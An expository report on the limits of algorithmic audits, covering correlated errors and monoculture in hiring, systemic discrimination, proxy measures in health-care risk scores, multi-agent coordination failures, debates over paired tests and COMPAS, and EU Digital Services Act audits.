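Real systems fall between those extremes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined nine commercial systems for recognizing speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They compared three competing products on each of eleven datasets. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. All three failed together on 12.9 percent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 percent expected from independent errors.

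A company can respond to an audit by cutting its product's error rate and still leave just as many people with no product that works. When Amazon's sentiment software became more accurate on one dataset, it corrected its errors on 78 cases that both competitors also got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that they got wrong too.

Some cases may be hard for any system, so shared software isn't the only possible cause of shared failures. Toups and colleagues roughly reproduced their results by assuming that about a quarter of cases were 3.5 times as error-prone as average. For the ten employers, that would mean a 70 percent error rate for a quarter of good applicants and about 3 percent for the rest, which still averages 20 percent. Even if the employers shared nothing and their errors were otherwise independent, about 1 in 140 good applicants would be rejected by all ten, instead of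 1 in 10 million.

People make overlapping errors too. When two dermatologists and two AI models judged the same photographs of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models'. But the models' results overlapped most for patients with the darkest skin, while the overlap between the dermatologists' results didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

Buying from different vendors may not do much to prevent applicants from being rejected by every firm if the vendors' models rank applicants similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top 25 percent. With 20 firms, independent rankings would leave about 0.3 percent of applicants without an interview, but the language models left about 20 percent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for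 the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of total exclusion.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from the candidate-screening company Pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and software uses their results to score them for each job. Pymetrics reuses the results for 330 days. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average share, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. This comparison is rough, but a more careful baseline using each position's own rejection rate was also lower than the observed rates.

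Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if each company decided independently. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the economists had made their résumés equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in quality. Ten independent recruiters would also turn down many of the same weak candidates. The Pymetrics data included no separate measure of quality, so we can't tell from them how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved a different result.

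When researchers had 495 Pymetrics models score 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But applicants would have had to try 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 positions would have been enough.

### A better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

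The table shows one case under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm 59.5 percent. Each cell gives the average value of the firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 124.1 | 123.0 |
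| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 127.2 | 123.3 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then average 123.3 points, less than the 124.1 they would average if both kept their own evaluators. The firm that chooses second gets the second person on the shared list, whereas an independent evaluator might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated. An auditor who tested only the algorithm's accuracy would miss this loss and correctly report that the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator.

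The loss here is under 1 percent, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. The stronger objection to monoculture is that the same people bear the errors every time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) tests that objection by asking who ends up with a job, not just who gets past screening. If ten employers have one opening each and 100 people apply, 90 will go without a job whatever the software, and more varied software might only change which 90. But people apply for jobs more than once. If employers' systems make independent errors, a good applicant who fails this month has a fair chance next month, while with one shared system she may fail for the same reason every time. Drawing on the philosopher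 Elizabeth Anderson, *Picking on the Same Person* argues that losing one opportunity is a normal part of life, but losing all of them prevents someone from taking part in society as an equal.

### Four stages that each pass

Disadvantages can also build up when systems act one after another. Suppose applicants must pass four stages, such as a search filter, a game, a recorded interview and a final ranking. At each stage, 50 percent of group A and 42.5 percent of group B pass. The ratio is 0.85, so every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule.

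| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
| **After stage 1** | 5,000 | 4,250 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **After stage 2** | 2,500 | 1,806 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| **After stage 3** | 1,250 | 768 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| **After stage 4** | 625 | 326 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Group B's overall success rate is about 52 percent (0.85⁴) of group A's. The combined process already fails the rule after two stages. An employer that runs all four stages can easily find the disparity by comparing the people who applied with the people it hired. The disparity is much harder to find when a school, an internship program, a recruitment agency and an employer each run one stage and keep their own records.

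### Discrimination inherited from earlier decisions

An employer can treat equally qualified people equally and still pass on discrimination from an earlier stage. Suppose it calls back 30 percent of applicants with experience and 20 percent of those without, regardless of race. Suppose also that, because of discrimination in hiring for first jobs, 60 percent of white applicants have experience but only 40 percent of Black applicants do. The employer will then call back 26 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants. A paired test would miss this gap, because the tester gives both applicants the same experience.

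In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) distinguish direct discrimination, which a paired test measures, from systemic discrimination, which enters a decision through earlier or parallel decisions. They developed the iterated audit to measure both. It tests each decision for direct discrimination and then estimates how that decision's result affects the next one.

In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car businesses. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was only 4 points. But a previous job raised the chance of a callback by 10 points, and Black applicants were less likely to get that first job. Taking this into account, the researchers estimated that about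 half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic. An ordinary paired test of that round would have measured only the other half. The estimate depends partly on a survey of managers about how often callbacks lead to jobs, so it is less certain than the callback gaps.

In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model write recommendation letters for the same résumés under male and female names, then asked hiring managers to rate the applications. Managers assigned 21 percent higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the gap shrank to an insignificant level. An auditor who tested only the managers would have found little wrong, because nearly all the disadvantage came from the letters.

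Discrimination by one employer can also reduce what workers earn from another, even if the two employers never deal with each other. In a laboratory experiment from an earlier version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues had two companies pay participants for the same work. One company paid members of one group less for equal effort. Members of that group who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated everyone alike.

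### An employment agency in Barcelona

In August 2026, the auditor Galdón-Clavell published *Applied and Filtered*, a rare study of a whole hiring process. It examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Its staff turn an employer's request into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results.

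The overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the audit found several disparities behind that result:

- For full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.
- For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the ratio was 0.79.
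- In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted.
- In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women paid less than those matched to men.
- People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force, were missing altogether, although someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

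An auditor could have found some of this without following the whole process, by splitting the shortlisting results by hours and salary. But a test of TalentClue's software alone would have missed the drop in architecture, which came after candidates had been matched. It would also have missed the over-55s, because an auditor can't compare how the software treats people who aren't in its database.

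Even this audit couldn't establish who was responsible. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters or search terms they use. The vendor did not disclose its matching rules to the agency or the auditors, and the data didn't include candidates' skills or work experience. The disparities could have come from the software, the staff, differences between the candidates or a mixture of all three.

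### When every user has an AI agent

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, can also work badly together even when each works well alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of people who shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per user. The teams generally produced worse results for the group, although each request was within a current model's abilities.

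In the computing simulation, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more computing than their budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents ever acted in teams of 4, compared with 10 percent in teams of 16.

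In the simulation of group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived.

These failures were often fixable. The researchers reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs then honored the request, compared with 46 percent without the rule. In the clinic, teams with clearer instructions did better than the single agent had done without them. But these fixes required someone to control the shared platform or instruct every agent, and in practice there may be no such person. The comparison also favors the single agent because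 it sees everyone's requests. Rival companies might not agree to share their requests with one agent, even if doing so produced better results for the group.

### Could auditors test a whole sector?

One response is for auditors to test whole sectors rather than single systems. The Pymetrics study shows that this is partly possible, but that the auditor needs records of what happened to the same person at different employers. A vendor has such records for its own clients, but to cover several vendors, someone would have to link their files, which raises privacy problems. The staffing reports that large American employers send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can't be used for this because they contain only anonymous totals.

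Group averages are easier to get but can hide the harm. In one set of experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*, systems failed the same individuals much more often than chance would predict, but the figures for racial groups showed little sign of this. Pooling jobs can also hide discrimination. Across all Pymetrics jobs, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 26 percent of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. A sector-wide audit therefore has to link the jobs while keeping the details of each one.

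It is also unclear who would order such an audit. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that the Commission use its investigative powers, or that lawmakers require vendors to give researchers access. The Commission has just rescinded its guidelines on adverse impact, so it seems unlikely to act soon. It can also act only on discrimination involving legally protected traits, so someone whom every employer rejects because of how she plays a game about risk may have no legal complaint.

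Finally, someone would have to be responsible for the result. If ten employers share one vendor, a regulator can reasonably start with the vendor. If they use different systems that happen to make the same mistakes, no single company has caused the problem. Even so, if one of the ten switched to an independent system with the same 20 percent error rate, the share of good applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. But that employer would pay for the change, and its own audit results would not improve.

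Toups and colleagues conclude that governments may need to monitor these combined outcomes and give companies a reason to improve them. A regulator could, for example, require large employers to use more varied screening methods. The regulator would first have to decide how many people employers may collectively shut out before anyone has to act, and there is no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for setting that limit.

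## Harms with no agreed measure

An audit with a clear target, a large sample and a fair comparison can still fail because it measures the wrong thing. Nobody can observe medical need or dignity directly, so auditors use a proxy, something they can count instead. They can catch a bad proxy if they have a better one to compare it with. For some harms nobody has a better one, and for others people disagree about what the proxy should measure.

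### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3 percent of scores for its program and asked doctors to consider other patients above the 55th percentile.

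The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race, on the assumption that the costliest patients need the most care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. For the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had reasons to distrust the health system.

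A simplified example shows how accurate predictions can produce this gap. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and the software predicts both perfectly. If the program admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000, a white patient needs four conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs five.

A paired test like the one for résumés would have missed this. Two patients with identical records but different races would have received the same score, because the software's inputs did not include race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the software's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health. Outside auditors rarely get all of this data.

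The researchers trained three new models on the same data to see how much the choice of outcome mattered. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
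| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these choices, yet the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles from the first to the last. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original product's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

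The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to make the algorithm predict a mix of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 percent. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients.

Even the better measure, a count of chronic conditions, includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how sick they are. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, led to the same conclusion as the count.

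### Construct validity

The health-care software had a problem with construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability, by contrast, is whether a measure gives consistent results. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable. Medical spending can be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of need.

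Jacobs and Wallach draw on psychology, education and political science to divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to spending as a measure of medical need.

| Aspect | Question | Answer for spending |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients usually cost more. |
| Content | Does it capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No. Spending also depends on access to care. |
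| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Partly. It rises with illness, but by less for Black patients. |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other things? | No. It picks up unequal access, which is related to race. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that weren't used to build it? | Not equally. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker. |
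| Hypothesis | Does it fit well-supported ideas about the concept? | Poorly. Average scores were nearly equal, though Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and white patients 1.2. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Some sick Black patients miss out on extra help. |

A measure's agreement with other measures is reassuring only if those other measures are sound. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many guilty ones. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that relies on arrests, and both sets of scores could be wrong in the same way.

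### Dignity, portrayal, surveillance and power

Auditors have no agreed way to measure whether software treats people with contempt. In his 2022 lecture *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a hiring product that scored a candidate's personality from a 30-second video about things like hobbies, giving an overall score of 8.98. A test of such software showed that wearing glasses or having a bookshelf in the background changed the scores substantially. Narayanan calls these products "elaborate random number generators" and thinks it demeaning for candidates to be judged by a machine that understands nothing about the job.

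The usual audit would not detect the insult. If software picks candidates at random, every group has the same chance, so with enough applicants the ratio of selection rates approaches 1.0 and passes the four-fifths rule. The bookshelf test goes further by showing that the scores are arbitrary. But candidates might object to a machine judging their character even if its scores were accurate.

Researchers who asked candidates how they felt could find little distress where many people would say there was a serious wrong, because a person can be insulted without feeling insulted. A candidate who never learns that software rejected her has no feelings about it to report, and people who have applied for hundreds of jobs may have stopped expecting respect.

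Counting how often women appear in images is easier than measuring how the images portray them. In 2015 Matthew Kay and two colleagues reported that women made up 11 percent of the people in Google image results for "CEO", although 27 percent of American CEOs were women. Some of the top results for women in construction were models posing suggestively in hard hats, and a simple count would record them as female construction workers.

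Auditors could have people, or a language model, rate thousands of images as demeaning or not. They would then have to show that the ratings capture what they mean by "demeaning", a problem that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines for language models used as judges. They would also need a standard to judge the results against. For example, a search engine might show women as 27 percent of CEOs to match the workforce, or as 50 percent to avoid suggesting that the job belongs to men. An auditor can measure how far the results are from either figure but can't determine which figure is right.

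Researchers have measured surveillance itself much better than its effects. Narayanan's team spent about two years trying to detect discriminatory ads, prices and recommendations online, but failed because the available methods were too fragile. Along the way, they had collected evidence of hidden trackers on a huge number of websites and apps, which they published instead. This evidence helped persuade companies such as Apple to restrict tracking. But a count of trackers can't show whether anyone avoided reading about a disease or a political group because of them.

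The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He could measure the drop in readership, but not what people lost by staying away. His study also depended on a sudden revelation, which let him compare views before and after it. The same comparison isn't possible for people who have assumed all their lives that someone is watching, because they have no earlier period to compare against.

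People can also lose power over decisions that affect them, even if the decisions are accurate. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) proposes that auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Auditors can easily check some parts of this, for example by reading a contract to see whether a city could drop its software vendor without losing its data, or by timing how long a welfare claimant waits to reach an official who can overrule the software.

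An agency may misread a low appeal rate as a sign that claimants are satisfied. If 1 percent of claimants appeal, some of the other 99 percent may not know that they can, and others may have decided that it is hopeless. An appeal also gives claimants no say in what the software is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it, as well as report harm afterward.

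### Whether the system should exist

All these tests take the system's purpose as given and measure how well the system serves it. Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald objected to this in a 2022 paper, which the AI Now Institute quotes. They argue that research on algorithmic fairness can keep people from asking, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" They also argue that it uses up moral energy that could go into deeper reforms.

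Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made the same point in a 2019 parody, *A Mulching Proposal*. An imaginary company uses software to choose elderly people to grind into a nutritious slurry. They apply the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency to the software and find that it doesn't choose equally among groups. The improvements they recommend leave the system better audited, but it still kills people.

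The parody shows that a system can pass a fairness test and still be monstrous. It is less helpful with real systems because everyone agrees that mulching people is wrong, whereas many people disagree about, for example, whether software should help judges decide whom to detain before trial. Narayanan argues that jailing someone over a prediction would be unjust even if COMPAS wrongly labeled Black and white defendants as high risk at the same rate. Someone who thinks a high enough risk can justify detention would disagree, and no error rate would settle the argument.

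Asking about purpose can also reveal a better alternative. Courts often detain people because they might miss a hearing. Researchers in New York studied why people failed to answer summonses for low-level offenses and found that the form had confused many of them. A clearer form and text reminders reduced missed hearings. An audit of software that predicts who will miss court would not have led anyone to redesign the form.

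The claim that audits reduce pressure for reform is harder to establish. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that a completed audit does this by making a system look legitimate. That surely happens sometimes, but the post offers little evidence of how often. *Gender Shades* is a counterexample, since campaigners used its error rates to argue for stopping police facial recognition. Evidence that a system works badly can weaken the case for having it at all, though that argument loses force if the company fixes the errors.

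Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not decide public policy, but they point out that whoever set the system's objective has already made a policy choice. In their view, an auditor should record who made that choice, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the software, and leave the decision to legislators, courts and the public. This seems right, though an agency could answer all these questions and carry on as before.

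### What a test that changes only race measures

Even the paired résumé test, one of auditors' strongest methods, rests on a disputed concept. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), by the sociologist and law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann, takes its title from a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on makeup to pass as a white man and a shop worker gives him a free newspaper. The sketch works like a paired test because only Murphy's apparent race changes, and he gets better treatment.

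Kohler-Hausmann agrees that this is discrimination, but denies that the test has isolated the effect of race. She holds, as most academics say they do, that race is a social category created by slavery, segregation and other institutions. It therefore affects what a person's other traits mean to an employer. Suppose a Black and a white applicant both list a high school diploma. Because many American schools are segregated and unequal, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse. If the researcher gives him a diploma from a well-known white school, the employer may make other assumptions. The researcher therefore cannot write a résumé that changes only the applicant's race.

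She concludes that a paired test is persuasive because people already believe that the two applicants deserve equal treatment. She imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, the numbers alone can't establish sex discrimination, because whether the gap counts as discrimination depends on what people think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

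The definition of discrimination affects what auditors should hold constant. Suppose an audit changes only the names on its résumés and finds callback rates of 20 percent for white applicants and 18 percent for Black applicants. A second audit also gives each applicant an address in a neighborhood where most people are of the applicant's race, and finds rates of 20 and 12 percent. Both sets of figures could be correct. One researcher may call the address a separate factor, while another may say that avoiding Black neighborhoods is one of the main ways employers discriminate by race. Narayanan takes the second view and says that audits that match applicants on everything but a name drastically underestimate discrimination.

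*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* identifies three main responses among scholars. Some say that a test changes the employer's perception of race, not race itself. Others divide race into components, such as skin color and neighborhood, and test those. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this kind of causal reasoning does not suit discrimination at all. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the criticism to studies of perception.

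Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend the causal account by comparing race to the color red. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. "Red" groups several shades together. In the same way, they argue, race groups many social and physical features, and it causes worse treatment if changing those features does. You can't change race without changing some of them, just as you can't change an object from red to blue and keep it crimson.

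Their method requires researchers to list which features they count as part of race, and different lists can lead to different verdicts. It therefore keeps the causal language but gives up the idea of a neutral test. The callback gap is still good evidence that employers treat the tested applicants differently, but an audit report should state what the auditor held constant and why.

### Narayanan's critique and the replies

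Narayanan argues more broadly that quantitative researchers who study discrimination tend to justify the status quo. He says they assume by default that there is no discrimination and put the burden of proof on those who allege it. US employment law divides the burden differently. Once a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer has to give a business reason for it, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have worked. Researchers have to choose a default, and they can't use their data to decide which.

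Narayanan also thinks researchers explain discrimination away. A 2018 study, some of whose authors worked for Uber, found that female drivers earned 7 percent less an hour than men. It attributed the gap to differences in location, experience and driving speed, and concluded that discrimination was not responsible. Narayanan responds that women may avoid some areas because they are unsafe, and may have less experience because harassment makes them quit. The study mentioned only in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to quit. It had no data on harassment, so his explanation is also unproven, but he is right that the study could not rule it out.

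Narayanan gives the example of Fortune 500 companies, where about 7 percent of the workforce but only about 1 percent of chief executives are Black. If managers rated white employees 2.5 percent higher than equally good Black employees in every quarterly review, the advantage would compound over 20 years, or 80 reviews, to a factor of about 7.2 (1.025⁸⁰), enough to account for the whole gap. He estimates that detecting a 2.5 percent bias would take tens of thousands of reviews, and calls such discrimination practically invisible to quantitative methods.

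A company with 50,000 employees produces 200,000 quarterly reviews a year, so the data exist, though outsiders can't see them. The bigger difficulty is construct validity. To show that the reviews are biased, the company would need another measure of how well people work, and most of its other measures, such as bonuses and promotions, depend on the same managers. The model is also crude because it assumes that reviews multiply one another, which may not be true.

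Narayanan says that almost none of the faults he lists are inherent in quantitative work, and he recommends building better datasets, following people for years and simply describing what the data contain. He worries most about policymakers adopting researchers' narrow definitions. In his experience, regulators pay attention to unequal selection rates and overlook other injustices, so the makers of dubious hiring software can correct those rates and keep selling it.

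Jacobs and Wallach are more hopeful. They argue that researchers can still measure a disputed concept if they state which understanding of it they are using and test the measure against that understanding. Doing so also helps separate arguments about measurement from arguments about values.

The COMPAS dispute shows the difference. Suppose a program scores 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. In group A, 500 will be arrested again, and in group B, 300 will.

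| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Of those, arrested again | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Labeled high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| Share of those people wrongly labeled | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people labeled "high risk" are arrested again, so the label means the same thing in each. The maker of COMPAS defended its program this way. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be wrongly labeled high risk, which was ProPublica's complaint. As long as the groups' arrest rates differ, no program that makes mistakes can equalize both the meaning of the label and the rates of both kinds of error. More data can't settle which matters more. Both sides also assume that arrests are a fair measure of crime,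 a separate question that better data could answer.

### A wider audit, and what it can't settle

Auditors can examine more than error rates. In 2022 Evani Radiya-Dixit, at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, published a review of three police deployments of facial recognition, one by London's Metropolitan Police and two by South Wales Police. The review considered accuracy, discrimination, the law, how officers used the results and whether there was independent oversight. All three deployments failed to meet its minimum legal and ethical standards. The AI Now Institute lists the review among the outside audits that have been important to campaigners.

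A review like this can reveal a missing legal basis or a lack of oversight that an accuracy test would miss, and it can use testimony from the people affected. But somebody has to choose the minimum standards. The AI Now Institute warns that such broader audits are prone to vague benchmarks and leave most of the work to those with the fewest resources. People who object to the police scanning faces in the street would also still object if a police force met every standard.

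One way to distinguish a missing measurement from a dispute about values is to ask whether people would still disagree if they had all the data they wanted. For most of these harms, they would disagree about fewer things.

| Harm | What better data could show | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected medical care | Who is sickest, and who gains most from extra help | Which of those groups should come first |
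| Insult to dignity | Whether candidates know that software judges them, and how they feel about it | Whether software should judge them at all |
| Demeaning portrayal | How often images meet a stated definition, and how they affect viewers | Which definition and which benchmark to use |
| Surveillance | What people stop reading, saying or attending | How much of this is acceptable for the sake of catching criminals |
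| Loss of power | Whether people can get a wrong decision corrected, and how quickly | Who should set the system's purpose |

Surveillance is the clearest case of a harm that goes unmeasured mainly for practical reasons. Researchers could track what people read and which meetings they attend before and after a city announces new cameras, and compare them with people in similar cities that have none. The study would be expensive and intrusive, but whether cameras change people's behavior is a factual question that it could answer. Dignity is at the other extreme, because the obstacle is one of principle. Even a perfect survey of job applicants would leave open whether an employer may let a machine judge their character.

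## What legally required audits say about broad social harms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to deal with some of these harms, even where nobody agrees how to measure them. They must examine their effects on elections, public debate and users' wellbeing, and pay independent auditors to check their compliance every year. Platforms have published two full rounds of audit reports since 2024, and a third is now coming out. Auditors often fault platforms for late notices and incomplete records, but they rarely judge whether a platform is damaging public debate or people's health.

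### Assess, reduce, audit

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of EU and national regulators. The list of these services includes Facebook, TikTok and X, as well as shops such as AliExpress and Zalando. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*.

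*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Article 34 of the Act requires a platform to assess its systemic risks every year. These fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic discourse or public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health or personal wellbeing. The platform must consider how its recommender system, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling contribute to each risk, and keep the supporting documents. Article 35 then requires it to reduce the risks it has found.

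Under Article 37, the platform hires an auditor, who gives an opinion on whether it has met each duty. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and sometimes the auditor reaches no conclusion. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform must publish a report that either describes how it will make them or justifies its refusal. The Commission decides for itself whether a company has violated the rules and can fine it up to 6 percent of its global annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

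Suppose a company finds that autoplay on its video app keeps teenagers awake, so it turns autoplay off for them after 10 p.m. An auditor can confirm the change in a few minutes with a test account. She would need a comparison group to learn whether teenagers now sleep more. To decide whether the company has done enough, she would need to know how much lost sleep is too much, and the Act doesn't set a limit.

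### What the auditors concluded

In the first round, three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19 services. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports. Most opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks were positive or positive with comments. Only X's auditor gave negative opinions, and the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion.

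The auditors' comments were mostly about procedure. For example, platforms have to do an extra risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when this rule applies. They did not name a feature that should have triggered an assessment, which would have meant deciding what counts as critical.

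In the second round, 19 of the 23 services covered received a negative overall opinion, but a few failures can be enough for that. Only 6 percent of the opinions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The table gives KPMG's figures for some of the duties.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative or no conclusion |
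|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 26% |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Keep minors safe and protect their privacy | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Auditors gave clean opinions far more often on the narrow duties than on the broad ones, but they were willing to fail a platform when they had proof. Platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43 percent of opinions were negative, compared with about 5 percent on the duty to assess systemic risks. Platforms are probably not much better at predicting their effects on democracy than at sending notices on time. The more likely explanation for the gap is that an auditor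 can prove a notice was late by checking its timestamp, but has no similar test for a poor risk assessment.

Auditors sometimes cannot determine whether a company has met even a simple duty. In the first round of audits, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave "no conclusion" on whether the company had kept its risk-assessment documents. FTI could not verify that X had retained them, or that they had ever existed.

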